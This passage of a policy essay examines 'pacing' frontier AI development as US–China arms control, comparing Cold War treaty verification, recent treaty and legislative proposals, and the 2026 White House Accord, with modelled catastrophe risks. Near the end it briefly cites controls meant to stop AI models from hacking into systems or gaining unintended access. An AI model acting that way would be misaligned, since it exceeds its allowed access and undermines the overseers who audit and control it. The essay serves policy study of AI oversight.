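Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. A hotline leaves the contest unchanged, while reconciliation ends it or makes it matter much less. Pacing would restrain the contest, but the two countries could remain rivals who disagree about Taiwan, trade and almost everything else.

Pacing is close to what Schelling and Halperin meant by arms control, since one of their three objectives was to reduce the risks of the arms competition. But they mainly wanted to prevent war, whereas pacing is meant to prevent a disaster that could happen in peacetime. It can therefore reasonably count as a third aim, although governments would pursue it by the methods of arms control.

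Enemies have accepted limits on weapons several times. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972, abolished their intermediate-range missiles from 1987 and cut their long-range warheads under START. Both countries still kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so neither could gain much by cheating a little. If the first country to develop superintelligence gained decisive power, a few months of successful cheating might decide the contest. A limit on AI could therefore be more like disarmament, which Schelling distrusted because a little cheating could be decisive.

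Cold War inspectors could also measure what they needed to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem with the 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, even though the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no similar test for whether an AI system will be harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but they don't yet have methods whose results all experts would accept.

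The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Like biological research, AI research has many peaceful uses and can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories. But training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide.

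Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They think it may be too early for limits on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, another Cold War tool. These measures could give the two governments practice in sharing information, but would not slow the AI race if both had decided to compete.

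### What each proposal would ask of a rival

The most demanding of the recent proposals is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips and check how they were used.

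The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for much less. It urges the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh count 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies by September. Such tools would give both countries a way to slow down if they later agreed to, without committing either to do so.

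Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

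The three proposals would require very different kinds of verification.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | What a rival would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Where the chips are, what they are running and what researchers are working on |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet, since developing the tools comes first |
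| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | American laboratories, by law | When a stronger model is ready, and whether it is already helping to build its successor |

Counting chips would be easier than finding out what they are used for. As Gan points out, a laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers, to make AI more capable or to make it safer. An inspector might see a data centre running at full power without knowing which. Researchers may also find ways to train better models on the same number of chips, so a limit on chips would slow progress less over time.

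A waiting period would be even harder for a foreign government to verify, because any violation would happen inside a company's own offices. Embedded evaluators could detect a violation, but they would report to Washington. Beijing would have to trust their reports or send its own evaluators, and American companies would worry that those evaluators would steal their methods. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American evaluators.

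A good verification system would show whether a laboratory was keeping to the limit without revealing how close it was to its next breakthrough. Rivals could then punish cheating, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend, and a country that had fallen behind would have less reason to panic. Inspectors used the neutron detector in a similar way, to check only one fact about a missile. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI research that both governments would accept.

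The main argument against slowing down is that rivals would not do the same. Gan's figures partly support this. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set for all three, the other two slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. An American law would cover several companies, but Chinese ones could carry on.

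Critics also say that regulation would protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh list the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow among those who have warned of this. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The criticism has some merit, since a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one. But it applies mostly to how a rule is written, and it does not show that the race is safe.

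Slowing down also delays whatever good AI can do in medicine and science, and it reduces danger only if people use the extra time well. In Gan's model, if safety research produced nothing, slower development would increase the total risk, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the period ended. A government that slowed its companies without supporting safety research could therefore increase the danger.

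### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after Washington and Beijing published the results of their summit, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

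The one-page accord calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor and assign a committee of independent board members to oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence that leaves open turning these steps into law.

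The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Better audits could still make the technology safer, but in Gan's model, companies respond to greater safety partly by racing faster. If all three companies devote 25% of their computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it falls to 4%.

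The accord also places no obligations on Chinese companies and makes no commitments to Beijing. Its most useful provision for other countries may be the call for controls to stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them unintentionally. If those controls work, there will be fewer American accidents to report through the incident channel. But as Gan notes, the companies do not have to publish the results of their audits, so Chinese officials cannot use them to judge whether American laboratories are being careful.

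On the day of the signing, IANS reports, Trump said publicly of the contest over superintelligence, particularly with China, that "you're going to have a winner and a loser". If Chinese leaders take him at his word, they will expect the United States to keep racing. In Tan's model, that expectation is enough to make racing China's best choice too.
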